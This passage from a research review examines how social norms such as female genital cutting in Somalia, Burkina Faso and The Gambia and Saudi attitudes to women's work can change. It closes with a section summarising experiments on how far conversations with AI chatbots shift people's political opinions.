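Campaigners disagree about whether to welcome such a change. A milder form might be a first step towards stopping, or it might remove the pressure to go any further. Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues (2025), in *A stepping stone approach to norm transitions*, built a model to tell the two apart. Families choose between infibulation (L), Sunna (M) and no cutting (H). The value of choice *i* is

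v_i = u_i − Σ_j s_ji p_j

Here u_i is what the family thinks of choice *i* itself, p_j is the share of families making choice *j*, and s_ji is how strongly those families disapprove of someone who chooses *i*. Families also differ in random ways, which the examples below leave out.

In the 2021 draft's worked example, infibulation is worth 0, Sunna 0.5 and no cutting 1. Disapproval is 1.5 between families who infibulate and families who don't cut at all, and 0.4 between families who infibulate and families who choose Sunna. Given these values, the outcome depends on how strongly Sunna families disapprove of not cutting. The table gives the value of each choice to a single family.

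| What everyone else does | Infibulation | Sunna | No cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infibulation | 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Sunna, with disapproval of not cutting at 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Sunna, with disapproval of not cutting at 0.75 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When everyone infibulates, no family will stop cutting outright, but families switch to Sunna because it is slightly better for them than continuing to infibulate. They then stop cutting altogether if disapproval of not cutting is 0.4 at that point, but stay with Sunna if it is 0.75.

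In general, Sunna is a stepping stone if three conditions hold. The disapproval a family faces for moving from infibulation to Sunna must not exceed what the family gains by moving (s_LM ≤ u_M − u_L). The same must be true of moving from Sunna to no cutting (s_MH ≤ u_H − u_M). And while everyone still infibulates, Sunna must be more attractive than stopping outright (s_LH − s_LM > u_H − u_M).

Making cutting safer can also keep some families from stopping. Suppose doctors make Sunna less harmful, raising its value from 0.5 to 0.75. Families will leave infibulation more readily, but stopping altogether now gains them only 0.25, so even the weaker disapproval of 0.4 is enough to keep them at Sunna. The change is still an improvement where infibulation would otherwise have lasted, but it leaves families worse off if they were about to stop cutting anyway.

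The early stages of a change are also a poor guide to how it will end. In the version of the example where cutting dies out, no family stops until about 86% have moved to Sunna, so for years a country on its way to ending cutting could look exactly like one that was stuck. A country where Sunna will persist could also look as if it were ending cutting, because the number of uncut girls can rise somewhat once families differ from one another.

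Gulesci and colleagues ran three tests on the Somali data, and all three suggest that Sunna will persist. La Ferrara (2025), a co-author, explains two of them in the talk *Changing Harmful Norms*. Sunna can be a stepping stone to no cutting only if people disapprove of one big step more than of two small steps combined. In that case, parents should be more likely to choose no cutting over Sunna in years when infibulation is rarer, but the data showed the opposite. The other test estimated the strength of each pressure from past choices and ran the model forward, but the model did not reach a norm of no cutting. The 2021 draft gave more reason for hope about communities where people expected little punishment for not cutting.

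Neither test provides very strong evidence. The first uses 38 yearly observations, or 60 when split by district, from a country where almost all girls are cut. The forecast assumes that past pressures will continue.

The same model's simulation also predicts that if a campaign moved 10% of Somalis from Sunna to no cutting, the rest would eventually follow. One reason to doubt this is that the theory assumes families would prefer not to cut if nobody disapproved, but the researchers found high support for Sunna when they piloted a later experiment in Somalia. Parents who want Sunna for religious reasons will not stop just because a tenth of their neighbours have. The 2021 draft acknowledges that Sunna can't be a stepping stone if people value it above not cutting.

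Because support for Sunna was so high, the full experiment focused on infibulation instead. It covered more than 8,000 people in 141 communities. One part tested public declarations. At community meetings, participants voted anonymously on whether to abolish infibulation and guessed how the others had voted. In some communities, the facilitator then drew a circle on the ground and asked everyone who favoured abolition to step into it.

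Gulesci, Ferreira and colleagues report in *Changing Harmful Norms through Information and Coordination* that the circle did not reduce infibulation on average, but did where people had already expected a lot of support. La Ferrara reports that in those communities 2.1% of daughters underwent infibulation, compared with 4.9% in similar communities that held only the vote. Where people had expected little support, the figures were 5.4% with the circle and 3.8% without it. Fewer people stepped forward in those meetings, and seeing this may have confirmed their low expectations.

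The circle did not always accurately reflect private support for abolition either. In 81% of communities, at least as large a share of people stepped in as had voted for abolition in private. Some of them were presumably going along with the crowd, and a family deciding whether it was safe to stop cutting could not have told which ones.

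## Burkina Faso and The Gambia: why one ban took hold and another was nearly repealed

Burkina Faso made female genital cutting a crime in 1996, and The Gambia did so in 2015. Roughly three in four women in each country had undergone it, and each law allowed up to three years in prison. Burkinabè courts convicted hundreds of people, and cutting became less common. Gambian courts convicted nobody for almost eight years. Seven months after the first convictions, most members of parliament present voted to advance a bill to repeal the ban. Since the two laws were so alike, the different outcomes must be mostly due to other factors.

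### Twenty years of argument before the law

Public campaigning against female genital cutting in Burkina Faso began in 1975, according to *The Impact of Legislation on the Hazard of Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting* (Crisman, Dykstra and colleagues, 2016). Thomas Sankara, the socialist revolutionary who ruled from 1983 to 1987, publicly banned the practice in 1985, though it was not yet a crime. In 1990 a presidential decree created a national committee to fight it. *Eradicating Female Genital Cutting* (Kudo, 2021) describes how the committee ran workshops for religious leaders, police and youth groups, broadcast on the radio and got the subject into the school curriculum. The committee met no strong political opposition.

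Burkina Faso's parliament passed its law against female genital cutting on 13 November 1996, and it took effect in February 1997. Offenders faced six months to three years in prison, a fine of 150,000 to 900,000 CFA francs (about $265 to $1,590), or both. If the girl died, the prison term was five to ten years. Anyone who knew of a cutting and failed to report it also risked a fine. In 2018 parliament raised the maximum prison term for non-fatal cases to ten years and made it an offence to publicly encourage cutting.

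Enforcement started slowly. Courts convicted 94 people between 1997 and 2005, then 686 between 2005 and 2009, of whom 646 were parents. The average prison sentence was two to three months. *Coercion versus facilitation* (Meroka-Mutua, Mwanga and colleagues, 2021) calls the Burkinabè approach "facilitation before sanction". Police toured villages to explain the law, and people could make reports anonymously on a free telephone line. Judges held public trials in the communities concerned, partly to punish and partly to explain why the practice was illegal.

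### Looking for a break in 1996

The effect of a law is hard to separate from that of two decades of campaigning. Crisman and colleagues tried to do so with a regression discontinuity design, which tests for a sudden shift in an outcome when a rule changes. Campaigns and schooling should change behaviour gradually, so if girls' risk of being cut dropped abruptly when the law passed, the law is the most likely cause.

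They couldn't simply compare girls born just before and just after the ban, because families cut girls at different ages and a girl born in 1990 might still have been at risk in 1996. Instead they took 34,917 women and girls from a 2010 national survey and estimated when each cutting happened by adding the girl's age at the time to her year of birth. That gave them a risk for each year:

h(t) = girls cut in year t / girls still uncut at the start of year t

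They fitted a smooth curve to these risks and allowed it to jump in 1996. Depending on the shape of the curve, the log-odds dropped by 0.30 to 0.39, which means that an uncut girl's odds of being cut in a given year fell by 26 to 32%. By a very rough extrapolation, this spared nearly 240,000 girls over ten years.

The timing is a weak point. The vote came only seven weeks before the end of 1996, so most cuttings of newborns that year happened before it. For older girls, the method dates many cuttings too early. A girl born in December 1990 and cut at six was cut after the vote, but the method could still count her under 1996. The figure for that year therefore mixes cuttings from before and after the ban, and some of the recorded drop may reflect the debate before the vote.

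As a check, the researchers tested ten other years as if the law had passed then, each in two ways. Chance alone should produce about one significant result in these 20 tests. They found two jumps and two drops, and the drop for 2000 was about as large as the law's estimated effect. None of the four appeared in both versions of the test, whereas the 1996 drop appeared with every curve they used. The check therefore supports the direction of the effect more than its size.

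Families also had a reason to hide illegal cuttings. When the researchers left out daughters whose mothers had answered for them, the estimated fall in the odds ranged from 15 to 37%. They acknowledge that norms could have changed substantially in the same year for other reasons, and they don't claim that a law would do as well in a country without Burkina Faso's history of campaigning.

The evidence on whether the ban led families to cut younger girls is mixed. The reported age at cutting rose just after the law passed, but Devex's *Burkina Faso* (2009) reports that the government and campaigners said cutters had switched to babies to escape scrutiny. Both could be true, since enforcement had become much more intense by 2009.

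### Seven homelands divided by a border

Kudo asked more broadly whether everything Burkina Faso had done since 1985 made a difference. Colonial borders split the traditional homelands of seven ethnic groups between Burkina Faso and Mali. Among women born in these homelands before 1985, 87% had been cut, with no marked difference between the two countries. Mali never banned the practice and made little effort to end it until the early 2010s, so it gives some idea of what would have happened in Burkina Faso without a campaign.

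The method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in the rate between Burkinabè women born before and after 1985 and subtracts the corresponding change in Mali. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both sides of the border equally, such as a drought or a shift in regional religious opinion. Kudo estimates that the Burkinabè efforts lowered the rate by about 16 percentage points.

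The comparison depends on the two countries having followed the same trend beforehand, and they may not have. On the Burkinabè side of the homelands, the rate was 89.0% for women born from 1965 to 1974, 83.3% for those born from 1975 to 1984, and 71.8% for those born from 1985 to 1994. In Mali it stayed flat. If the early 5.7-point fall began a steady trend with some other cause, that trend would account for about half of the 11.5-point fall that followed.

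Kudo replies that some girls born between 1975 and 1984 were still uncut in 1985, so Sankara's campaign could have reached them. A formal test also suggested that an earlier trend was unlikely to explain the whole effect. Another possible explanation is the campaigning that Crisman and colleagues date to 1975, since girls born that year were the first whose parents could have heard it from the time their daughters were born.

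This study provides little evidence about the law's effect, because everyone in the Burkinabè sample was born by 1995 and more than 90% of those who had been cut were cut before the ban. Kudo therefore credits the decline mainly to a change in what people wanted. In the divided homelands, 21% of women and 16% of men in Burkina Faso thought cutting should continue, compared with 69% of both in Mali. The gap was just as wide among older women, whose parents had cut them at almost the same rate on both sides of the border. The committee's head told the UN that warnings about complications in childbirth had helped change minds, because Burkinabè people care so much about having children.

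The surveys began only after 1985, so they can't show how opinion changed from before then. Kudo argues that if Burkinabè people had always disliked cutting this much, it is hard to see why they used to practise it as often as Malians did. But social norms can lead people to follow a custom they dislike. The campaign may also have revealed existing dislike as well as creating more, and we can't separate the two because the surveys had no questions about what people expected of their neighbours. Some Burkinabè respondents may also have hesitated to defend cutting to an interviewer because it was a crime.

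Meroka-Mutua and colleagues used a more discreet method in three pairs of matched villages along the same border. Half the respondents heard a list of five harmless activities and told the interviewer how many they planned to do, but not which ones. The other half heard the same list plus a sixth item, cutting a daughter or granddaughter. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share of people who plan to cut, without anyone having to admit it.

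By this measure about 14% of the Burkinabè villagers planned to cut a girl, and the practice was more widespread in the Malian villages. The samples were small for this technique and don't represent either country. Also, 14% of the Burkinabè villagers said outright that they would continue even if everyone else in their community stopped. In the threshold model, these are the families who won't stop no matter how many others do.

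The share of Burkinabè women who had undergone cutting fell from 76% in 2010 to 67% in 2015. The studies indicate that cutting was already declining before the 1996 ban, that the ban probably sped up the decline, and that the campaign accounted for much of the change.

### A ban that belonged to a fallen president

In 2015 Yahya Jammeh, who had taken power in The Gambia in a 1994 coup, ordered a ban on cutting. He was an unlikely reformer, since his government tortured and killed opponents and in 1999 he had called campaigners against cutting "enemies of Islam". *Navigating the politics of backlash* (Somji, 2025) draws on documents and five interviews to suggest that he wanted to please foreign donors, who supply much of the government's revenue, though Gambian women's groups had also pressed for the ban. The law set penalties of up to three years in prison, a fine of 50,000 dalasis (about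 $1,300 at the time), or both, and life imprisonment if the girl died.

Jammeh lost an election about a year after the ban. Most Gambians knew of the ban, but many assumed it had ended with his rule, and the new government of Adama Barrow did nothing to correct them. Somji thinks the law's origin under a dictator damaged its credibility from the start. That can't be the whole explanation, because Sankara had not been elected either. Kudo suggests that a stable regime made the Burkinabè government's commitment more believable, whereas The Gambia changed governments soon after its ban.

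The Gambia's ban was also further from public opinion. Two years before it, 65% of Gambian women wanted cutting to continue. In 2020, 53% believed their religion required it. Gambians trust religious leaders far more than they trust parliament, and most of the country's imams regard cutting as part of Islam.

In January 2023 someone tipped off GAMCOTRAP, a Gambian organisation that campaigns against cutting, about a ceremony for eight girls in the Central River Region. One of its local coordinators told the police. That August a court convicted a cutter and two mothers and ordered each to pay 15,000 dalasis (about $250) or spend a year in prison. The fine was far below the maximum, but *Inside the campaign that stopped The Gambia reversing its FGM ban* (Touray, 2026) puts it at up to half a year's income for a rural woman.

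Abdoulie Fatty, a well-known imam who had served at Jammeh's State House, travelled to the region with a delegation and gave the women the money to pay their fines. The Gambia Supreme Islamic Council then issued a religious ruling in favour of cutting and asked the government to reconsider the ban. Many Gambians were shocked that the state might imprison cutters, who are often respected older women.

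### From 42 votes to 19

In March 2024 Almameh Gibba, a member of the National Assembly, introduced a bill to repeal the ban. Members voted 42 to 4 to advance it. Some supporters of repeal had signalled that they would target the ban on child marriage next, according to AWDF (2026), a fund for African women's organisations.

Members also asked for more consultation, so the bill went to a committee for several months. Women's groups brought survivors to testify and sought an opinion from Al-Azhar University in Cairo, a leading centre of Islamic learning. Al-Azhar found that Islam does not require cutting. Foreign donors privately threatened to withdraw money. President Barrow kept quiet until June, when he said his government would abide by the ban. In July the committee recommended keeping the ban, and the Assembly rejected the bill by 34 votes to 19.

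Some of the 42 members who had voted to advance the bill may only have wanted a debate. Somji reports that others privately opposed cutting but were afraid to say so, and that the committee's report let them vote against repeal at less political risk. Like the families they represented, these members each feared being seen to stand alone. The later vote therefore doesn't show that more than half of the 42 changed their minds about cutting.

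The events that newspapers and researchers commonly call a backlash were certainly a backlash against the law, but there is no evidence yet that more families took up cutting or became more attached to it. Women's support for the practice fell from 65% in 2013 to 46% in 2020, while the ban was in force but unused. The share of women who had been cut barely changed, from 75% to 73%, though that figure mostly reflects decisions made long before. Both surveys were done before the convictions, so they can't show how people reacted to them.

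### The Supreme Court case

After losing the vote, Gibba and seven others asked the Supreme Court to strike down the ban, arguing that it violates the constitutional rights to religious and cultural freedom. Somji dates the case to July 2024, while Amnesty International's *Women should take the lead in the fight against FGM* (2026) dates it to April 2025.

In August 2025 a one-month-old girl, Sarjo Conteh, bled to death after being cut. A court later acquitted three women charged in connection with her death. Touray, who campaigned against the repeal bill, says the ban has pushed cutting underground and towards younger girls, because parents think infants heal quickly and that cutting them leaves less evidence. Secrecy is a plausible motive, but by 2020, well before anyone had been convicted, about one Gambian girl in five was already being cut before her first birthday.

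The court began hearing the case in December 2025, according to The Citizen's *Court sits on ban of genital mutilation* (2025). In July 2026 it closed the plaintiffs' case when their last witness, who lives in the United States, failed to appear. The Point's *Supreme Court rejects plaintiffs' bid to expunge National Assembly records* (2026) reports that the state then opened its defence with parliamentary records of how the 2015 law had passed. The judges heard medical experts the next day and adjourned to 14 July. The case was still pending in early August, and no ruling had been reported by autumn 2026.

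Somji expects the court to uphold the ban and the government to keep neglecting it, which would preserve the law but protect few girls.

### Why neighbours stay silent

A model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Matthew Jackson explains how a law can go unenforced. Police rarely see private offences, so they depend on reports. But people who break the same law tend not to report it, because they would draw attention to themselves. When a law is far from what people already do, there are many offenders and few potential informers, which makes offending even safer.

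Suppose ten neighbours learn of a cutting, and only those who have obeyed the ban might report it, each with a 10% chance. If nine have broken the ban, the family runs a 10% risk of being reported. If only two have, the risk rises to 57% (1 − 0.9^8). The same police force and penalty therefore deter far more when most neighbours have complied. Acemoglu and Jackson conclude that governments should tighten such laws in steps, so that at each stage most people comply and are free to report those who don't.

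| | Burkina Faso | The Gambia |
|---|---|---|
| Women aged 15–49 who had undergone cutting | 76% (2010) | 73% (2020) |
| Women who wanted the practice to stop | 91% (2010) | 46% (2020) |
| Longest prison term in the original law, unless the girl died | 3 years | 3 years |
| Convictions in roughly the first eight years | 94 | 3 |

The model fits this contrast well. Reporting depends on how many people still break the law, not on how many women were cut as children, and far more women had turned against cutting in Burkina Faso than in The Gambia. Burkina Faso also made reporting easier with an anonymous reporting line. In The Gambia, the report that led to the first convictions came from a campaign organisation.

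There are three reasons for caution. Burkina Faso has more than six times as many people as The Gambia, so the gap in convictions is smaller once population is taken into account. The Burkinabè opinion figure dates from 14 years after the ban, so some of that opposition may be a result of the law rather than a reason for its success. And Burkina Faso went straight to a complete ban instead of tightening its law in steps, after a campaign that had apparently served the same purpose as the milder laws in the model.

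### The threat of going to court

A law can also change a custom without anyone going to court. Gani Aldashev, Jean-Philippe Platteau and colleagues model a dispute that village elders would normally settle by custom. The elders lose authority when villagers take disputes elsewhere, so if the weaker party can threaten to go to court, the elders have a reason to offer her a better deal. This moves the custom towards the law.

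Suppose a daughter inherits nothing by custom, but a new law entitles her to 50% of her father's land. Going to court would mean legal fees and her relatives' anger, which together are as bad for her as losing 20% of the land. She will sue unless the elders offer her at least 30%, so they offer it. Now suppose local judges dislike the law and apply it only one time in five. A lawsuit would then win her 10% on average, which isn't enough to make up for the fees and anger. The elders know she won't sue, so she gets nothing. If the law had entitled her to only 30% and judges had always applied it, she could have held out for 10%. A moderate law can therefore help her more than a radical one, provided that judges are more willing to enforce it.

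For cutting, the weaker party might be a mother who wants to spare her daughter against the wishes of her husband's family. Under the model, the Burkinabè ban should have strengthened her position, because prosecutions were real and village leaders had a reason to keep the police away. Villagers told Meroka-Mutua and colleagues that if a cutting went wrong, they would have to take the girl to hospital and the staff would report them. A reluctant mother could use that argument at home, but no study has measured whether mothers did. The model also fits cutting less well than inheritance, because land can be divided, while families can compromise over cutting only by delaying it or choosing a milder form.

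In The Gambia the same mother had little to threaten anyone with before 2023. The convictions could have changed that, but by paying the fines, Fatty removed most of the penalty and showed that a powerful religious leader would support families who cut. The light sentence didn't calm opponents either, because people who believed cutting was a religious duty saw any conviction as an attack on their faith. This suggests that a mild penalty isn't enough to make a law seem moderate.

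Both models also treat the law as fixed, but Gambians who disliked theirs could try to repeal it. While nobody enforced the ban, it protected few girls but gave its opponents little to organise against. The first serious attempt to enforce it nearly led to its repeal. A government in that position has to build support before it prosecutes many people, as Burkina Faso did, but girls remain at risk in the meantime.

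### Less money for persuasion

Prosecutions remain rare, even after a sharp rise. Courts handled 711 cases in 2025, according to UN figures cited in allAfrica's *Female Genital Mutilation* (2026). About four million girls are cut each year, so there was roughly one case for every 5,600 girls.

Funding for persuasion is shrinking at the same time. Funding for the main UN programme against cutting, which pays for community discussions and public declarations, fell 45%, from $29.6 million in 2024 to $16.3 million in 2025. The United States has dismantled its aid agency, and Britain is winding down its largest programme against the practice. In Burkina Faso, the police had already reduced their village visits to fight an insurgency.

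If the Burkinabè ban worked because so many people had already turned against cutting, these funding cuts will do the most harm where a law exists but opinion is still divided, as in The Gambia. Donors will also have less influence the next time a parliament considers repeal, because they have less money to threaten to withdraw than they did in 2024.

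## Saudi Arabia: telling people what their neighbours really think

Village classes and police tours take years and need steady funding, but telling people what their neighbours think can take a minute. The best evidence that this can change behaviour comes from Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually have the final say on whether their wives take a job. In a national survey of young married men in early 2018, only 4% had a wife who worked outside the home. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, asked whether husbands were reluctant to let their wives work because they misjudged what other men thought about it.

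### What the men thought and what they guessed

The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, all with some college education. In October 2017 the men came to a hotel in 17 groups of about 30. Each group came from one part of the city, and on average a man knew 15 of the other 29.

The men answered questions on their phones, in chairs turned so that nobody could read a neighbour's screen. The researchers presented the survey as a general one about the labour market and included questions on topics such as the minimum wage. Each man said whether he agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the other 29 men in his group agreed. The closest guess in each group won a $20 gift card.

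In all, 87% of the men agreed, but the average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

Some men might have given a modern-sounding answer to please the researchers. To check, the team surveyed about 1,500 married men nationwide using the same discreet list method that other researchers used on the border of Burkina Faso and Mali. Support was 80% with this method and 82% when the team asked directly, so the support seems real.

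This support may be shallow, though, since a man can think women should be allowed to work and still prefer that his own wife stay at home. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated the finding that people underestimate support, but the patterns were markedly different for questions about how women's work affects the family.

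In a 2010–2011 survey, 79% of Saudi men aged 18 to 35 already agreed that a married woman could work outside the home if she wished. Men may have underestimated this support because they seldom talked about it. In a 2020 survey, 59% said they rarely or very rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives. Men who answered "very rarely" underestimated support by about 40 percentage points, compared with about 4 for those who answered "very often". But the survey can't show whether silence causes men to underestimate support or whether men who expect disapproval keep quiet.

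### After the men saw the true figure

Half the men, chosen at random, then saw a chart of how many people in their own group had agreed. Next, every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that sends women openings for jobs outside the home. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men and got usable answers from 381.

| Outcome | Men not told | Men told |
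|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Signed up, among men who had guessed correctly or too low | 21.4% | 33.5% |
| Signed up, among men who had guessed too high | 30.9% | 28.2% (not significant) |
| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had since interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife now worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% (not significant) |

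The later percentages are based on small numbers of women and on what their husbands reported. In the group that saw the chart, 31 wives had applied for jobs, compared with 11 in the other group. Eleven had been to interviews, compared with two, and 18 had jobs outside the home, compared with 14. The experiment shows that more wives looked for work, but the difference in employment is too small to conclude that more found it.

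Some of the extra applications may also have come from the job service's weekly emails rather than from a lasting change in husbands' beliefs. Their beliefs did change, however. Men who had seen the chart guessed that 57% of their neighbours supported women working outside the home, while the other men guessed 44%. Even 57% is far below the support most of them had seen on the chart, so they had either forgotten the figure or decided that their group was unusual.

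Bursztyn and colleagues ran a second experiment in early 2020 with a survey company that was hiring 291 women for a day. The women could telephone people from home, or interview them in shopping malls for 20% more pay plus transport. The company told half of them that 82% of young married Saudi men supported women working outside the home. Of the women who were told this, 33% chose the mall and 27% turned up there, compared with 18% and 15% of the others. Because the company recorded attendance, this is firmer evidence about behaviour, though it concerns a single day's work. The company also told all the women that it supported the government's plan to bring more women into employment, so the survey figure added to official encouragement.

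### Why the truth can change what people do

Suppose a husband values his wife having a job at 3, counting both her wages and her wishes. He also loses 0.1 for every 1% of men who he thinks would disapprove. If he believes that 63% of men approve, he expects 37% to disapprove, a loss of 3.7, so he keeps her at home. Once he learns that 87% approve, the expected loss falls to 1.3 and he lets her work, though he still values her job at 3.

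The news changes the decision only for husbands who place a middling value on the job. A husband who values it at 1 will refuse either way, and one who values it at 5 will agree either way. This may be why 68% of the men who saw the chart still took the gift card. Another possible reason is that many of their wives already worked from home.

The researchers didn't ask the men for their own opinions again after showing them the chart, so they can't rule out that it persuaded some of them. But the effect was just as large among men who already supported women working outside the home, so persuasion was probably not the main cause.

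Telling people what their neighbours think works only if more people privately reject the custom than others realise, listeners believe the figure they hear, and the figure describes people whose opinion matters to them. The Saudi chart did well on all three conditions because it showed answers that men from the same area had just given in the same room. However, the mechanism doesn't require the figure to be true, so a convincing fake should work as well.

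A trial in Somalia met the same conditions. People voted anonymously on abolishing infibulation at community meetings, and at some of these the organisers announced the result. Gulesci and colleagues found that correcting people's beliefs with this announcement made infibulation 39% less likely two years later. Many families switched to the milder Sunna form, but parents also became more likely to plan not to cut their younger daughters at all. Adding the public declaration, in which supporters stepped into a circle, did no better than the announcement alone.

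In Ethiopia, Gichohi and colleagues tried a weaker message. In 2023 they ran an experiment with about 2,400 parents they had surveyed two and a half years earlier. Interviewers told two-thirds of them how many women or men in "one of the communities close to yours" had said that girls should not be cut. The message changed neither the parents' own views nor their beliefs about their neighbours. Fathers who heard it were 8 percentage points less likely to say they planned to cut a daughter, but mothers' plans did not change. The result for fathers comes from only 246 men and weakens once the researchers allow for the number of outcomes they tested. It is also hard to attribute to a corrected belief, since the fathers' beliefs about others had not changed.

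The choice of community may explain why beliefs did not change. In each region, the researchers used the figure from the community where opposition to cutting was highest without reaching 100%. The figure was accurate but not typical of the region, and parents had little reason to treat it as evidence about their own village.

### Sixty countries

People outside Saudi Arabia also underestimate support for women working outside the home. In *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?*, Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) asked similar questions of 66,214 people in 60 countries with more than 80% of the world's population. A majority in every country agreed that women should have the freedom to work outside the home, from 61% in Pakistan to virtually everyone in the United States. People in every country underestimated this support, by 20.6 percentage points on average. They underestimated men's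 support by 28.6 points and women's by 13.1.

Some of this gap probably reflects uncertainty rather than a firm belief that others disapprove. Nobody can guess above 100%, so where 98% of people agree, almost every mistake is an underestimate. Someone with no idea might say 50%. The gap was smallest in Indonesia, at 7 points, where support was only 66%. Telling people who are unsure the true figure would still correct their guess, but it might not change their behaviour if they hadn't been worrying about disapproval.

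National figures may also be a poor guide to the views of the people whose opinion a family cares about. In an experiment with about 500 people in Texas, the researchers told a randomly chosen group how many Americans support giving women priority for leadership jobs. Support among men was about 11 points higher than this group had thought, and they raised their guess for men in Texas by almost 8 points. People do seem to apply national figures to those around them, but this helps only where local opinion resembles national opinion.

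### When most people do support the custom

In parts of Bangladesh, most husbands and wives don't approve of the wife working outside the home. Iversen, Barooah and colleagues (2026), in *Intricate Dawn or Window for Rapid, Transformative Change?*, asked couples from 903 households in 50 northwestern villages about their own situation, not about women in general. More than 90% of husbands and wives approved of the wife earning money at home, but 41% of husbands and 45% of wives approved of her working outside it, such as in a garment factory. Only 17% of husbands and 21% of wives approved of her selling fish in a market.

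Mistakes about others' views of factory work mostly ran in the opposite direction from those in Saudi Arabia. About half the husbands guessed that approval was the most common answer among other men in the village. Those who were wrong mostly approved of factory work themselves and assumed that others agreed. Iversen and colleagues asked for the most common answer, not a percentage, so the direction of the error can be compared with the Saudi gap but its size can't. An accurate message would mainly tell the families most open to change that they are outnumbered, and the researchers conclude that correcting beliefs has little to offer in these villages.

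The Ethiopian researchers designed their experiment to avoid the same danger. They left out parents who already believed that opposition to cutting was higher than the figure in the message, and villages where it actually was higher. In the Afar region, most men supported cutting in every community surveyed, so the interviewers gave parents there only the figures for women. This was a responsible way to protect girls, but it means the experiment can't show what would happen if a government gave everyone all the figures.

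Mali may be a harder test. *Correcting Misperceptions About FGM* describes an experiment planned for July to October 2026 in Bamako, the capital, and no results are available yet. In the Malian border areas that Kudo studied, most people wanted cutting to continue. If opinion in Bamako is similar, telling people the true level of support would give them an argument for cutting.

Accurate information can also weaken support for a reform that people think is more popular than it is. In 20 of the 60 countries, people overestimated support for giving women priority in hiring for leadership jobs. Canadians thought almost 70% of women favoured the policy, but most women did not.

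Opinion can also change soon after someone measures it. In a survey of about 3,500 Bangladeshi households, 52% of women in 2021 approved of women working full time in fish farming. By 2023 the share had fallen by more than 10 percentage points, so a campaign still using the 2021 figure would have wrongly told people that most women approved.

### Messages that pull people towards the average

Even when the true level of support is good news on average, it can discourage people who had guessed too high. In the Saudi example, a husband who values his wife's job at 1 and believes that 95% of men approve will let her work, because he expects disapproval to do him only 0.5 worth of harm. If he learns that the true figure is 87%, the expected harm rises to 1.3 and he changes his mind. Among the 126 real husbands who had guessed too high, sign-ups fell by less than 3 percentage points after they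 saw the chart, which could easily be due to chance.

*The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz et al., 2007) reports the best-known measurement of this effect. The researchers told 290 households in California how their electricity use compared with the neighbourhood average. Households that had used more than average cut their use by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day, but those that had used less increased theirs by 0.89. When the researchers added a smiling face to the low users' notes, the increase largely disappeared. A campaign against a harmful custom could likewise praise families who have already stopped, instead of only telling them how many others have not.

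This risk matters more when average effects are small, because harm to one group can then cancel much of the benefit to another. Mertens and colleagues (2022), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies of nudges, including norm messages, and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data, correcting for journals' preference for positive results, and estimated an average effect of 0.04.

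*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoided much of this problem by including every trial that two large American nudge teams had run. The average nudge increased the targeted behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. The Saudi chart raised sign-ups by 8.5 points, so a government sending the same message to millions of husbands should probably expect a much smaller effect.

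## AI assistants that persuade and advise people one at a time

The Saudi chart gave every husband the same kind of figure and could not answer his objections. An AI assistant can respond to whatever a person says, much as a good village facilitator does, and can talk to millions of people at once. Researchers have tested how well such conversations persuade people, mostly on political questions in Britain and North America. One conversation can clearly change what someone thinks. It is harder to say whether it can change a custom, because customs also depend on what people expect of one another.

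### How far one conversation moves people

In 2024 Costello and colleagues reported that people believed a conspiracy theory less after discussing it with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that such conversations can have a durable effect. But a person can drop a conspiracy theory without anyone else's agreement, so belief in one is a poor model for a custom like cutting.

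*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments since then. British adults, who gave almost 77,000 responses, discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes. The researchers told each model which position to argue for. People rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group.

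Lin and colleagues tested the same idea on voters two months before the 2024 US presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report an average shift of two to three points, and more than ten in a separate experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts. People had probably thought less about psychedelics than about Trump, which may be why their views moved further. Views on a custom tied to religion and family honour are likely to move less, as views on the candidates did.

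*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants exchanged typed messages with either an AI or a human about one of ten British policies. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had three weeks' notice. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

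| Conversation | Shift right afterwards, on a 100-point scale | What remained later |
|---|---|---|
| AI on 707 British political issues | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% of the effect after a month (GPT-4o only) |
| AI on the 2024 US presidential election | 2–3 points | About a third of the effect after a month |
| AI on ten British policies | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Human persuaders on the same ten policies | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5–10 months (not significant) |

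The AI's effect lasted longer than the human persuaders' effect, but only about a seventh of it remained. This matters for customs because years can pass between hearing an argument and making the decision. Parents who hear a case against cutting when their daughter is born may not decide until she is five. They would presumably need to hear it again, and these experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

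The researchers also paid people to have these conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it would be hard to get people to spend 14 minutes on such a discussion without paying them.

### Many claims, some of them false

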